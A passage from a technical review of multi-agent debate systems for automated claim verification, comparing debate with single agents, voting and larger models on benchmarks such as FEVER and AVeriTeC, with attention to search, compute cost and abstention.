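| Wikipedia for both agents | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| Web for both agents | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
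| Wikipedia for one, web for the other | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |

Two agents without tools beat one by an average of 4.8 points across the four datasets. Giving them both kinds of search added another 19.3 points. Agents with two different tools scored 5.5 to 11 points higher than agents with two copies of the same tool.

Usmanova and colleagues' results suggest why a second kind of search would help. On SciFact, the search component of AIC CTU, a leading fact-checking system, found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, while simple word matching found 22%. On AVeriTeC, word matching did better, with 13% against 7% for AIC CTU. When a system checks many kinds of claims, there is no way to know in advance which search will suit the next one.

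Rewriting the query in response to the opponent is the part that depends most on debate, but it made much less difference. Compared with searching for the original claim in every round, it added 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ, or at most five claims out of 200. The quality checks helped on all four datasets, by up to 4.5 points. Adding rounds raised accuracy on FEVER up to the third round, but a fourth lowered it slightly.

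Live search makes the scores harder to interpret. In one case, the web agent judged a claim about the Fort Myers police refuted after finding that the head of the department had recently died. The dataset's label, which dated from before the death, was "supported". Search can also make the task too easy by finding the published fact-check that a claim came from, and Jeong and colleagues describe no filter against this. Finding these fact-checks would favour web search on AVeriTeC in particular, although the Wikipedia pair did about as well there as the web pair.

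### Searching in the middle of a debate

In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues added a search to a debate with fixed sides. Their system, ED2D, has two teams of four agents, one arguing that a claim is true and the other that it is false. The teams give opening statements and rebuttals, then debate freely. During the free debate, a search module looks up as many as five names or concepts on Wikipedia. It takes these from the claim, so the search doesn't respond to the teams' arguments. A language model labels each retrieved passage as supporting, refuting or neutral, and the teams use the passages in their arguments.

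All the agents ran on GPT-4o. One of the three test sets, Snopes25, contains 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed between January and June 2025, after the model's training data ended. ED2D judged 77.9% of them correctly, compared with 74.1% for the same debate without search. The gains on the other two sets were 1.4 points on Weibo21 and 2.8 points on FakeNewsDataset.

The form of the debate seems to matter more than the search here. On Snopes25, a single GPT-4o agent with retrieved evidence scored 69.4%, and a simpler debate between two agents with evidence scored 70.7%. The five-stage debate scored higher than both without retrieved evidence. But Wikipedia may contain little about recent rumours, and a debate with eight debaters and several judges also uses far more computation than a single agent.

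Han and colleagues then tested how ED2D's explanations affect people. They recruited 200 native English speakers, who each judged ten true and ten false claims. Some saw only the claims, while others also saw ED2D's verdict and debate, the Snopes article, or both. Half the participants got claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other half got claims it had judged wrongly. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

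| What readers saw | False claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

A correct debate helped readers almost as much as a professional fact-check, but readers did worse with an incorrect debate than with no explanation. Even when shown beside the correct Snopes article, an incorrect debate lowered accuracy on false claims from 81.2% to 68.0%. Han and colleagues had warned participants that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable.

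Weighting these results by how often ED2D was right on Snopes25 gives a rough estimate of its overall effect. Readers would judge about 73% of false claims correctly with ED2D's explanations and 63% without them. For true claims, the figures would be about 74% and 68%. Readers would do better on average but worse on the claims ED2D gets wrong, which they can't easily recognise. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only 25 people.

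Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, tie the search more closely to the argument. In their system, PROClaim, a plaintiff argues for the claim and a defence argues against it. In each round, both identify a gap in the evidence and propose a query, which a presiding agent refines. The query draws on the last four messages, the gap, and whatever the agent found lacking in its own previous argument. A filter then discards passages that repeat what the agents already have:

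novelty(d) = 1 − max cos(e(d), e(p))

The novelty of a new passage d is 1 minus its highest similarity to any passage p in the existing evidence, and the filter accepts d only if its novelty is at least 0.20. If its closest match has a similarity of 0.85, its novelty is 0.15 and the filter rejects it. After the debate, the two sides swap roles and argue the case again, and three judges running on different models vote on the verdict.

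PROClaim was right 81.7% of the time on claims from Check-COVID, with abstracts from the medical database PubMed as the evidence. A standard debate scored 10.0 points lower. Removing PROClaim's progressive search lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points but raised the average agreement between its judges from 0.468 to 0.599, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement in a panel is therefore a poor sign that it has seen enough evidence.

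The size of the gain is uncertain. The 81.7% comes from combining three runs with accuracies of 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a wider spread than the gain. Chowdhury and colleagues also left out claims without a definite label and counted every "inconclusive" verdict as "supported". They justify the counting rule by analogy with a court, where the accused goes free if the case isn't proven. The rule is strange for a fact-checker because it treats a lack of evidence as confirmation.

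### Splitting the claim, and skipping the debate

Some claims need several searches because one fact is needed to find the next. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, by Lo, Shalin and colleagues, gives the example of a claim about a film that "the star of Respiro" made with Tom Cruise, in which Bonnie Hunt also appeared. A system has to identify the star before it can look for the film. Their system, CARP, splits such a claim into sub-claims and uses a graph of the people and things mentioned to replace vague phrases like "the same movie". It then searches in up to four steps, adding what it has already found to each new query.

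A support team and a refutation team then debate the sub-claims. Each team contains agents that run on different models, in the hope that they won't share blind spots. Unlike DebateCV's debaters, an agent can change its position after reading the other team's statements, as long as it explains why. A separate moderator gives the verdict.

Lo and colleagues tested CARP on HOVER, whose claims need evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles, and on FEVEROUS claims that need only text evidence. They report macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each label equal weight. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CARP scored 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than the best earlier system in each test with retrieved evidence. Those earlier systems used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of the lead may come from better models. With two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, CARP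 was ahead on HOVER claims that needed two or three articles but behind on those that needed four and on FEVEROUS.

Lo and colleagues also removed parts of the small-model version to see how much each contributed:

| Part removed | Loss, 2-article claims | Loss, 4-article claims | Loss, FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between teams | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Step-by-step search | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
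| Graph that clarifies sub-claims | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Debate helped, but on the harder claims it helped less than stating the sub-claims clearly and searching in steps. Mixing models scored up to 2.8 points higher than using a single small model, but part of that gain may come from the extra drafts. Each model writes its own draft and another call merges them, which raises the number of calls per three-article claim from 29 to about 46.

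Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, take the opposite approach and skip the debate when the evidence already agrees. GPT-4o reads ten articles from a web search and labels each one as supporting or refuting a health claim. The system then computes an agreement score:

σ = Σ r·w·v / Σ r·w

For each article, r is 1 if it covers the claim's main concepts and 0 otherwise, v is +1 for support and −1 for refutation, and w counts how many of six features it has, such as an experimental setup, limitations and statistical significance. If σ is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, the side with more weight wins. Otherwise two agents debate, one with the supporting articles and one with the refuting ones. For example, if the supporting articles have a total weight of 15 and the refuting ones 5, σ is (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5, and the agents debate.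 If the totals are 18 and 2, σ is 0.8 and there is no debate. The weights favor articles that look like scientific papers, even if they are unreliable.

Between 50% and 65% of claims needed no debate. Debating the rest raised the overall macro-F1 from 74.3 to 82.4 on HealthFC (everyday health claims) and from 78.3 to 81.4 on TREC-Health (consumer health questions), but lowered it from 85.5 to 83.1 on SciFact. The final scores were 1.4 points above the best non-debating system on HealthFC, 0.8 above it on TREC-Health and 4.7 below it on SciFact. Chen and colleagues report the best of three runs for every method. TREC-Health has only 113 questions, so the 0.8-point lead there amounts to about one question.

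### How much comes from searching, and how much from arguing

Most of these comparisons change one part of a debating system at a time. Systems that don't debate can show the effect of repeated searching more directly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested several such systems on 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0 (a set of deliberately difficult Wikipedia claims). All the systems used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model.

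The simplest system searches once and passes up to eight passages to a judge. The "gate" system prompts the model to check whether anything is missing and, if so, searches again. The "ledger" system starts with a list of questions to answer. The most flexible system is an agent that chooses what to search for and read, and it can search up to six times. Each system ran on small stores built from the annotated evidence, where almost any search succeeds, and on the full collections, which contain about 20 million Wikipedia passages and 72,768 web documents. The table gives percentage accuracy on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, in that order.

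| System | Annotated evidence | Full collections | Model calls per claim, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 81.0 / 74.2 / 65.0 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 36.0 | about 1 |
| Gate | 81.0 / 68.8 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 55.9 / 34.0 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Ledger | 81.0 / 69.9 / 64.0 | 63.0 / 57.0 / 37.0 | about 4.6 |
| Searching agent | 80.0 / 66.7 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 51.6 / 42.0 | 7.7 to 10.9 |

The single search's score fell by 17 to 29 points with the move to the full collections, and further searching never recovered more than a few of those points. The agent's 6-point lead on AVeriTeC is the best evidence that it might help, but the 95% interval runs from −3 to +15. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%.

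On FEVER, searching more gave the judge complete evidence for fewer claims. The single search delivered a complete set of annotated sentences for 54 of the 66 claims that had one. The agent found a complete set for 48 but passed it on for only 43, leaving out needed sentences for the other five. A debater that picks its own evidence could easily do the same. A stronger model might choose better, and many models available in late 2026 are much stronger than this one.

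Pavlíček and colleagues also traced where the single search went wrong. On the full collections, it made 90 errors on claims with annotated evidence. In 68 of these, some of that evidence was absent from the collection, missed by the search or dropped before the judge saw it. In 20, the judge had the complete evidence and still gave the wrong verdict, and the other two were technical failures. With the small stores, the judge had the complete evidence in 56 of 62 errors. This division is approximate because other documents may contain the same facts, and for AVeriTeC's full collections "complete" means only that the judge saw a passage from every cited page.

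Better arguing could help with some of the errors made on complete evidence. In four AVeriTeC cases, the passages showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge answered "not enough evidence" because the passages didn't cover the event itself. A debater assigned to refute the claim would probably have argued that this origin counted against it. Other errors occurred when the judge entered a verdict that contradicted its reasoning. For a claim that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions, the judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted it, then entered "supported". An automatic check detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A program that took the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have fixed all five errors of this kind without debate.

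So arguing can repair the most errors when the evidence is complete, but that is also when an agent has the most correct verdicts to lose. When the evidence is incomplete, debate has to lead to better searches. Tool-MAD gained 0 to 2.5 points from rewriting queries, which suggests that this effect is small, even compared with chance variation between runs. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the full collections, the judge received the same request for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. Accuracy changed by 2 to 5 points without new evidence or an opponent.

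Tool-MAD's larger gain came from combining two kinds of search. A single agent could also use both, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test that. A three-round debate takes at least 13 model calls, six for each debater and one for the judge, not counting the calls that score the answers. Testing a single agent with both tools and the same number of calls would show how much of the gain depends on having an opponent.

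## Debate compared with one agent, a vote and a larger model

A debating system can beat a single agent for reasons other than the debate, such as Tool-MAD's second kind of search and its extra model calls. To isolate the effect of debate, an experimenter has to give every method the same evidence and the same amount of computation.

Debate should be compared with simpler methods that use the same amount of compute. A fact-checker could instead use a larger model, let a single agent reason for longer before it answers, or ask the same model several times and take a majority vote (self-consistency). If any of these works as well as debate with the same compute, there is little reason to use debate, at least for accuracy.

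### Counting the cost

Resource use can be measured in several ways that don't always agree. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six measures: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools such as search engines. Two methods rarely match on all six, so *PACE* uses a one-sided rule. Suppose a debate uses 20,000 tokens per claim and a vote uses 18,000. If the vote is at least as accurate, debate has no advantage over it at that budget. If the debate is more accurate, whether it has an advantage at an equal budget remains open, because it also used more tokens.

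Counting only the answers understates the cost of debate, because agents also have to read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the messages from the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second counts the messages they read, where r is the length of an answer divided by the length of the prompt and answer together. For the single agent in the 2025 version of DebateCV, r was about 0.34. At that ratio, three agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as about eight independent answers (6 + 6 × 0.34). A vote among three agents would use well under half as many.

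Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including debate. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline that used repeated answers. In 53 of those comparisons, the multi-agent system was no longer ahead when measured against the stronger baseline.

### The Tribunal study

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for claim checking. In two earlier tests with retrieved web pages, the team's system, Tribunal, did slightly worse than a single judge while making 12 to 13 times as many model calls. But the judge was right on only 50 of 100 claims in one test and 39 of 100 in the other, fewer than if it had always answered "refuted". It was impossible to tell whether the models misread the pages or the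 pages themselves were poor.

The new study therefore removed the search. It used 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. Always giving the same answer would score at most 35%. For each claim, every procedure received the same packet of passages, usually eight. Some passages were questions and answers that annotators had written about the claim. The rest had been written for other claims on similar topics, and nothing in the packet showed which were which.

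A Tribunal hearing starts with an advocate and a challenger, which are separate calls to a language model. The advocate looks for the strongest case the evidence allows, and the challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Either can propose findings for or against the claim, and each finding must include a quotation. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the cited passage.

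An auditor then reads the remaining quotations along with the claim and the packet. It does not see which role proposed each quotation, or whether that role thought it supported or refuted the claim. The auditor decides whether each quotation shows the claim is true, shows it is false, or does neither. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes further rules, for example about dates and units.

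The program also derives the verdict. If the accepted findings all point the same way, the verdict is "supported" or "refuted", and if they point both ways, it is "conflicting evidence". Pavlíček and colleagues call such a verdict a certificate. If there are no accepted findings, the Tribunal abstains, which the researchers scored as "not enough evidence". A fourth role writes the explanation but can't change the verdict.

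A hearing consists of two independent readings followed by an audit, and the advocate and challenger never reply to each other. The study therefore tests whether dividing the work among opposing roles helps, but not whether rebuttals do.

### Results on identical evidence

The main models were the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested judges from two other model families, Gemma and Nemotron. A definite verdict in the table is any verdict except "not enough evidence".

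| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of those correct | Calls per claim | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 1.1 | 3,754 |
| One judge, Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 1.1 | 3,824 |
| One judge, Gemma 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 1.1 | 3,909 |
| One judge, Nemotron 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 1.0 | 3,585 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 5.5 | 18,678 |
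| Tribunal, all Qwen 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 3.7 | 17,244 |
| Tribunal, all Qwen 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% | 3.6 | 16,709 |

For the vote, the 9B judge read the same passages five times in different orders. This gave ten more correct verdicts than a single reading, a gain of 3.3 points with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.7. The 9B Tribunal used nearly as many tokens as the vote but got 22 fewer verdicts right than the single judge. Four versions of the Tribunal that mixed models scored between 153 and 164.

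The Tribunal did better when its certificates replaced the 9B judge's verdicts and the judge's verdict stood in all other cases. This combination got 195 claims right, one fewer than the vote, and used about 21,000 tokens per claim. The certificates corrected 16 of the judge's wrong verdicts and overturned seven correct ones, compared with 17 and seven for the vote. For this model, opposing roles and an audit therefore helped about as much as asking the same question five times.

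Unlike a vote, a certificate comes with quotations that an editor can check, which could justify using the Tribunal even if it is no more accurate. But a genuine quotation doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one of the earlier tests with web pages, certificates corrected three of the judge's verdicts, and when Pavlíček and colleagues read the reasoning, they found it unsound in two of the three.

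### Abstentions and the cautious larger judge

The Tribunal lost to the single judge mainly because it often gave no verdict. The 9B version abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge got right. When the Tribunal gave a verdict, it was correct slightly more often than the judge. It also almost never gave a verdict of conflicting evidence, because that requires the auditor to accept findings on both sides. Only two of the study's 958 certificates had that verdict, so the Tribunal had almost no chance of getting right the 45 of 300 claims for which it was the correct answer.

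In most abstentions, the advocate or challenger had proposed a finding but the program hadn't accepted it. The 9B proposers put forward 388 findings, and the program accepted 208. For 129 of the others, the auditor judged that the quotation neither supported nor refuted the claim. The program's rules blocked another 24. One such rule caused an abstention on a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The packet contained three figures, all between 8% and 11%, and the 9B, 27B and Gemma judges each answered "refuted". In the 27B Tribunal, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor also judged that they refuted the claim. But the auditor had given the comparison a period, 2017–2020, that the claim didn't mention, so the program rejected the finding. The other five versions of the Tribunal abstained too.

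The 27B judge did worse than the 9B judge for a similar reason. It answered "not enough evidence" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. One claim named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet gave the crime and the sentences but not the names. The 9B judge called this a minor gap and answered "supported", as the annotators had. The 27B judge wrote that it couldn't fully verify the claim without the names.

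The larger judge arguably followed its instructions better, because the prompt allows "supported" only if the evidence establishes the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues developed that prompt with the 9B model and ran every model with reasoning mode off, so a different setup might have favoured the larger one. Fine-tuning might also help, because it can teach a model how strict the annotators were. This may be why the largest gain from using a bigger model on AVeriTeC, in the full-size HerO, came only after fine-tuning.

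The mix of claims doesn't explain the ranking. If the claims had the same mix as AVeriTeC's development split and each procedure kept its accuracy on each type of claim, the vote would score about 72%, the 9B judge 66%, the 27B judge 59% and the 9B Tribunal 57%. The last two would do worse than always answering "refuted", which scores 61%.

### Why the auditor's model mattered

Pavlíček and colleagues used the 27B model for the proposers in one version of the Tribunal and for the auditor in another, with the 9B model in the remaining roles. Certificates were correct 79% of the time with the larger auditor and 81% with the smaller one, a difference well within the margin of error. They had expected the larger auditor to produce more reliable certificates.

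The auditor's model largely determined how a hearing ended. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models made the proposals. Two versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75% of claims. Even Nemotron, by far the weakest judge, did no visible harm when it served as the challenger.

It is unsurprising that the proposers' model matters little in this design, because a proposer can only point to a passage, and with about eight short passages, even a weak model can usually find the relevant one. The auditor then has to decide what the passage proves, which is most of what a single judge does. The 27B auditor was as cautious as the 27B judge. Given findings from the same 9B proposers, it led to 68 accepted findings in support of claims, compared with 106 for the 9B auditor. The proposers' model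 would probably matter more if they had to search the web or work out a long argument.

Using an auditor from another model family didn't make the errors more independent either. Pavlíček and colleagues kept the 27B proposers but replaced the 27B Qwen auditor with Gemma. Among claims that the 27B judge got wrong and the Tribunal certified, the certificate was also wrong on 32 of 59 with Gemma and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. When each model judged alone, the errors of Gemma and the 27B Qwen model were more alike than those of the two sizes of Qwen.

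The largest improvement in the study came from combining models that differed in caution. Certificates from 27B proposers and a 9B auditor raised the 27B judge's score by 10 points to 186, but the 9B judge had reached the same score alone in a single call.

### When the annotated evidence is missing

A fact-checking system also has to recognise when it can't answer. To test this, Pavlíček and colleagues gave four of the procedures packets that contained only passages written for other claims. None of the four abstained every time:

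| Procedure | Definite verdicts, of 300 | Matching AVeriTeC's label |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 9B | 43 (14%) | 27 |
| One judge, Qwen 27B | 21 (7%) | 17 |
| Tribunal, all Qwen 9B | 38 (13%) | 28 |
| Tribunal, 9B proposers and 27B auditor | 25 (8%) | 19 |

These verdicts aren't all mistakes, since a passage written for a related claim may happen to settle the one being checked. A judge may also use what it remembers from training, although the prompt forbids this. But some verdicts had no basis. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage said that another statement had appeared on "a prank website called React 365". In the 9B Tribunal, both proposers quoted this as evidence against the claim, and the auditor agreed. The quotation was in the passage, so it passed the program's check, and the Tribunal certified the claim as refuted.

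As with DebateCV's New Zealand quotation, finding the quoted words in the evidence doesn't show what they are about. The 27B auditor did reject the React 365 quotation. Its caution helped when the evidence was missing, although it had made the Tribunal miss correct verdicts when the evidence was there.

### Equal budgets on other tasks

Researchers had questioned debate's advantage at equal compute well before the Tribunal study. In 2024, Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' setup on school mathematics and found debate did no better than a vote with the same number of answers. Smit and colleagues reported the same year that debate didn't reliably beat self-consistency and was more sensitive to its settings. The 2026 studies compare the methods at more compute budgets and with newer models, but none tests claim checking.

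Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the tokens each system could use for reasoning. Answering the questions requires finding several facts in sequence, such as a person and then that person's birthplace. In the debate, two agents answered, criticised each other's answers and passed everything to a third agent, which gave the final answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent across two datasets and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

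| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | One agent, prompted to think longer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 42.0 |

On average, debate led only at the smallest budget, where none of the systems could reason usefully. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens added less than a point to the single agent's average score. Some individual results differed. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder dataset at 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for the single agent prompted to think longer. The budget excludes the tokens that agents spend reading each other's messages, which favours debate.

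Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. An agent's message can draw only on its context, so it can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. If a single agent has the full context and uses it perfectly, messages from others can't help. Real models don't use their context perfectly, so Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the context is damaged. When they replaced 70% of the words with random ones, a chain of agents that each handled one step beat the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what a fact-checker gets from a poor search, the single agent stayed ahead. They didn't run this test with debate.

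Reading also takes up room that an agent could use for reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give each agent a fixed window of W tokens for both. With n agents, the room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

where q is the length of the question, m the length of a peer's message and c a small overhead. In claim checking, q would include the evidence. If the window is 4,000 tokens, the claim and evidence take 2,500, each message takes 300 and the overhead is 100, an agent working alone has 1,400 tokens for reasoning. In a group of three it has 800, and in a group of five only 200.

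Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency for five open models on four reasoning tasks, using the same context windows and numbers of agents. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of 980 settings, and debate did significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest with small windows and almost disappeared with large ones. Models in late 2026 can read far more than 4,000 tokens, so a fact-checker would use small windows mainly to limit costs.

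*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics and 6.6 on a general-knowledge exam. The agents corrected more errors than they introduced, but the debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, even though it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found a small advantage for debate when methods were matched by estimated running time. The study used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that models answer from memory. A single answer scored 64.3%, a vote over ten answers 68.7%, and a two-round debate among four agents 70.0%. Debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote is smaller than the margin of error of about 3 points on each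 score. The highest score, 71.4%, came from mixture-of-agents, in which several models propose answers, rewrite them after reading the others', and pass them to a final model that combines them.

Model size mattered much more in this test. No combination of 8B models reached 53%, so all did worse than a single answer from the 70B model, even when they used more computation. The proposers' size also mattered, unlike in the Tribunal. Mixture-of-agents scored 69.6% with 70B proposers and an 8B model combining their answers, but only 52.9% with 8B proposers and a 70B model combining them. The results probably differ because the proposers have to supply the knowledge in MMLU-Pro, whereas in the Tribunal study it was already in the packet.

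### Where debate did much better

The largest gain for debate is in checking answers to mathematical problems. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a side experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to accept or reject 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Each problem had one correct answer and two or three wrong ones.

Five agents, all GPT-5.2, debated each answer for up to five rounds. One checked the algebra, another whether the theorems applied, and a third solved the problem independently. The other two looked at boundary cases and ran numerical checks. In every round, each agent had to answer an opposing argument and carry out a new check. The system accepted an answer only if at least three agents found that the evidence supported it. The table gives averages over three runs.

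| Measure | One judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of accepted answers that were correct) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall (share of correct answers accepted) | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every answer judged correctly, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Debate accepted more of the correct answers than the single judge did, so it wasn't just stricter. But it used up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test a vote or a judge that reasoned for longer. Both systems ran GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting, so raising the single judge's setting would have been an obvious alternative to debate.

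A rough calculation suggests that voting alone could account for much of the gain in precision. If five judges erred independently, each at the single judge's average rates, a majority vote would accept about six wrong answers and 31 or 32 correct ones, giving a precision of about 84% for five calls. Real judges running on the same model would share many errors, so their precision would probably be lower. The estimated recall is only 54%, compared with 64% for debate, so the debate may have helped agents recognise correct answers that a vote would reject.

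*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) did match the budget. Its agents had to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task, including checking claims against given evidence. Two different models debated only if they disagreed at the start. They were prompted to add missing evidence and concede good points instead of trying to win. A program checked their quotations, and a judge gave the verdict.

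Cooperative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged an F2 score of 83.5 over ten runs, against 81.0 for the better of the two models alone. F2 combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The score fell to 62.1 when the two models had to defend opposing sides. The cooperative debate also beat self-consistency at about 14,700 tokens per response, and it beat a vote between the two models even when the vote used 28 calls.

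On the claim-checking task, the cooperative debate had an F2 score of 85.1, compared with 82.3 for Llama alone. But F2 rewards flagging too many errors. If 60% of responses contained a mistake, for example, flagging every response would score 88. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, the same debate scored 75.1 in a single run, below Llama's 76.9. With Llama as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, it scored 77.4. So the evidence that debate improves claim checking with equal resources is weaker than the F2 scores suggest.

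### What differs between the results

Debate's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. VeRA improved precision by 37 points over a single model call. When debate beat a vote that used similar compute, the margin was much smaller, such as the 1.3 points Wunderlich and colleagues found.

The favourable results also come from tasks where an agent can contribute something new. In VeRA, an agent could solve the problem by another method or test a special case, which gave the others information that wasn't in the original prompt. Chen and colleagues' debaters were different models with different blind spots, and the gain shrank when one was much weaker than the other. In the Tribunal study, by contrast, every agent could read all the evidence, which fitted into about eight short passages. Gemma made similar errors to Qwen, which suggests that models from different companies don't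 necessarily have different blind spots.

Finally, the tasks differ in how often the default verdict is correct. If the panel in VeRA isn't convinced, it rejects the answer, which is correct for 137 of the 195 answers (70%). Tribunal's default is "not enough evidence", which is correct for only 45 of the 300 claims (15%). A procedure that requires strong proof will therefore look much better when it filters a set of mostly wrong answers than when it has to reach a verdict on claims that the evidence usually settles.

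## What discussion adds to a vote

With annotated evidence, a single GPT-4o agent was right on 81.6% of AVeriTeC claims. If three agents each had that accuracy and their errors were unrelated, the probability that all three were right would be 0.816³, or 0.543, and the probability that exactly two were right would be 3 × 0.816² × 0.184, or 0.368. A majority vote would then be right on 91.1% of claims.

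When He and colleagues had three GPT-4o agents vote on the 500 claims, accuracy was 81.8%. The vote got one more claim right than the single agent, while independent agents would have got about 47 more. To see how closely linked the errors must have been, suppose that the three agents act as one on a share ρ of the claims and err independently on the rest. If p is the accuracy of one agent, the accuracy of the vote is

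A = ρp + (1 − ρ)(3p² − 2p³)

For A to be 81.8%, ρ has to be about 0.98. In this simple model, ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors.

The gain can also disappear because a vote amplifies whatever verdict the model usually gives. If an agent is right 70% of the time on one claim, a vote of three is right 78% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time on another claim, the vote is right only 22% of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as independent agents are added, provided the correct answer is each agent's most likely one. By their formula, a vote of 25 independent agents, each 81.6% accurate, would be right more than 99% of the time. But if the agents' most likely verdict is wrong, adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

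In a discussion, an outvoted agent can explain why the others are wrong. Whether this helps depends on how the others respond, and the main theories of debate make different assumptions about that.

### A discussion that only counts answers

Choi and colleagues used five copies of a small open model to compare voting with three forms of discussion on seven benchmarks, none of which involved checking claims. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 76.9% for a vote and 73.8% for the best form of discussion. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

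Much of the vote's lead with Qwen came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0% and a two-round discussion in which every agent read every answer scored 76.0%. On the five multiple-choice benchmarks, the same discussion matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. Claim checking is probably more like those benchmarks than like arithmetic, because it also involves choosing from a short list of answers.

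Choi and colleagues also found that the method used to extract final answers can change whether discussion or a vote scores higher. On school mathematics, discussion scored 75.3% and a vote 67.0% with the extraction method from Du and colleagues' study. When the agents were told to put their answers in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and a vote 94.0%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore have come from a program that misread correct answers.

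To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a claim is false, and each of three agents has an urn with two balls marked "refuted" and one marked "supported". Each agent draws a ball at random, announces the verdict and puts the ball back. Then every agent adds one ball to its urn for each verdict announced, including its own. The urns now hold six balls, and there are four possible results:

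| Agents that announced "refuted" | Probability | Share of "refuted" balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
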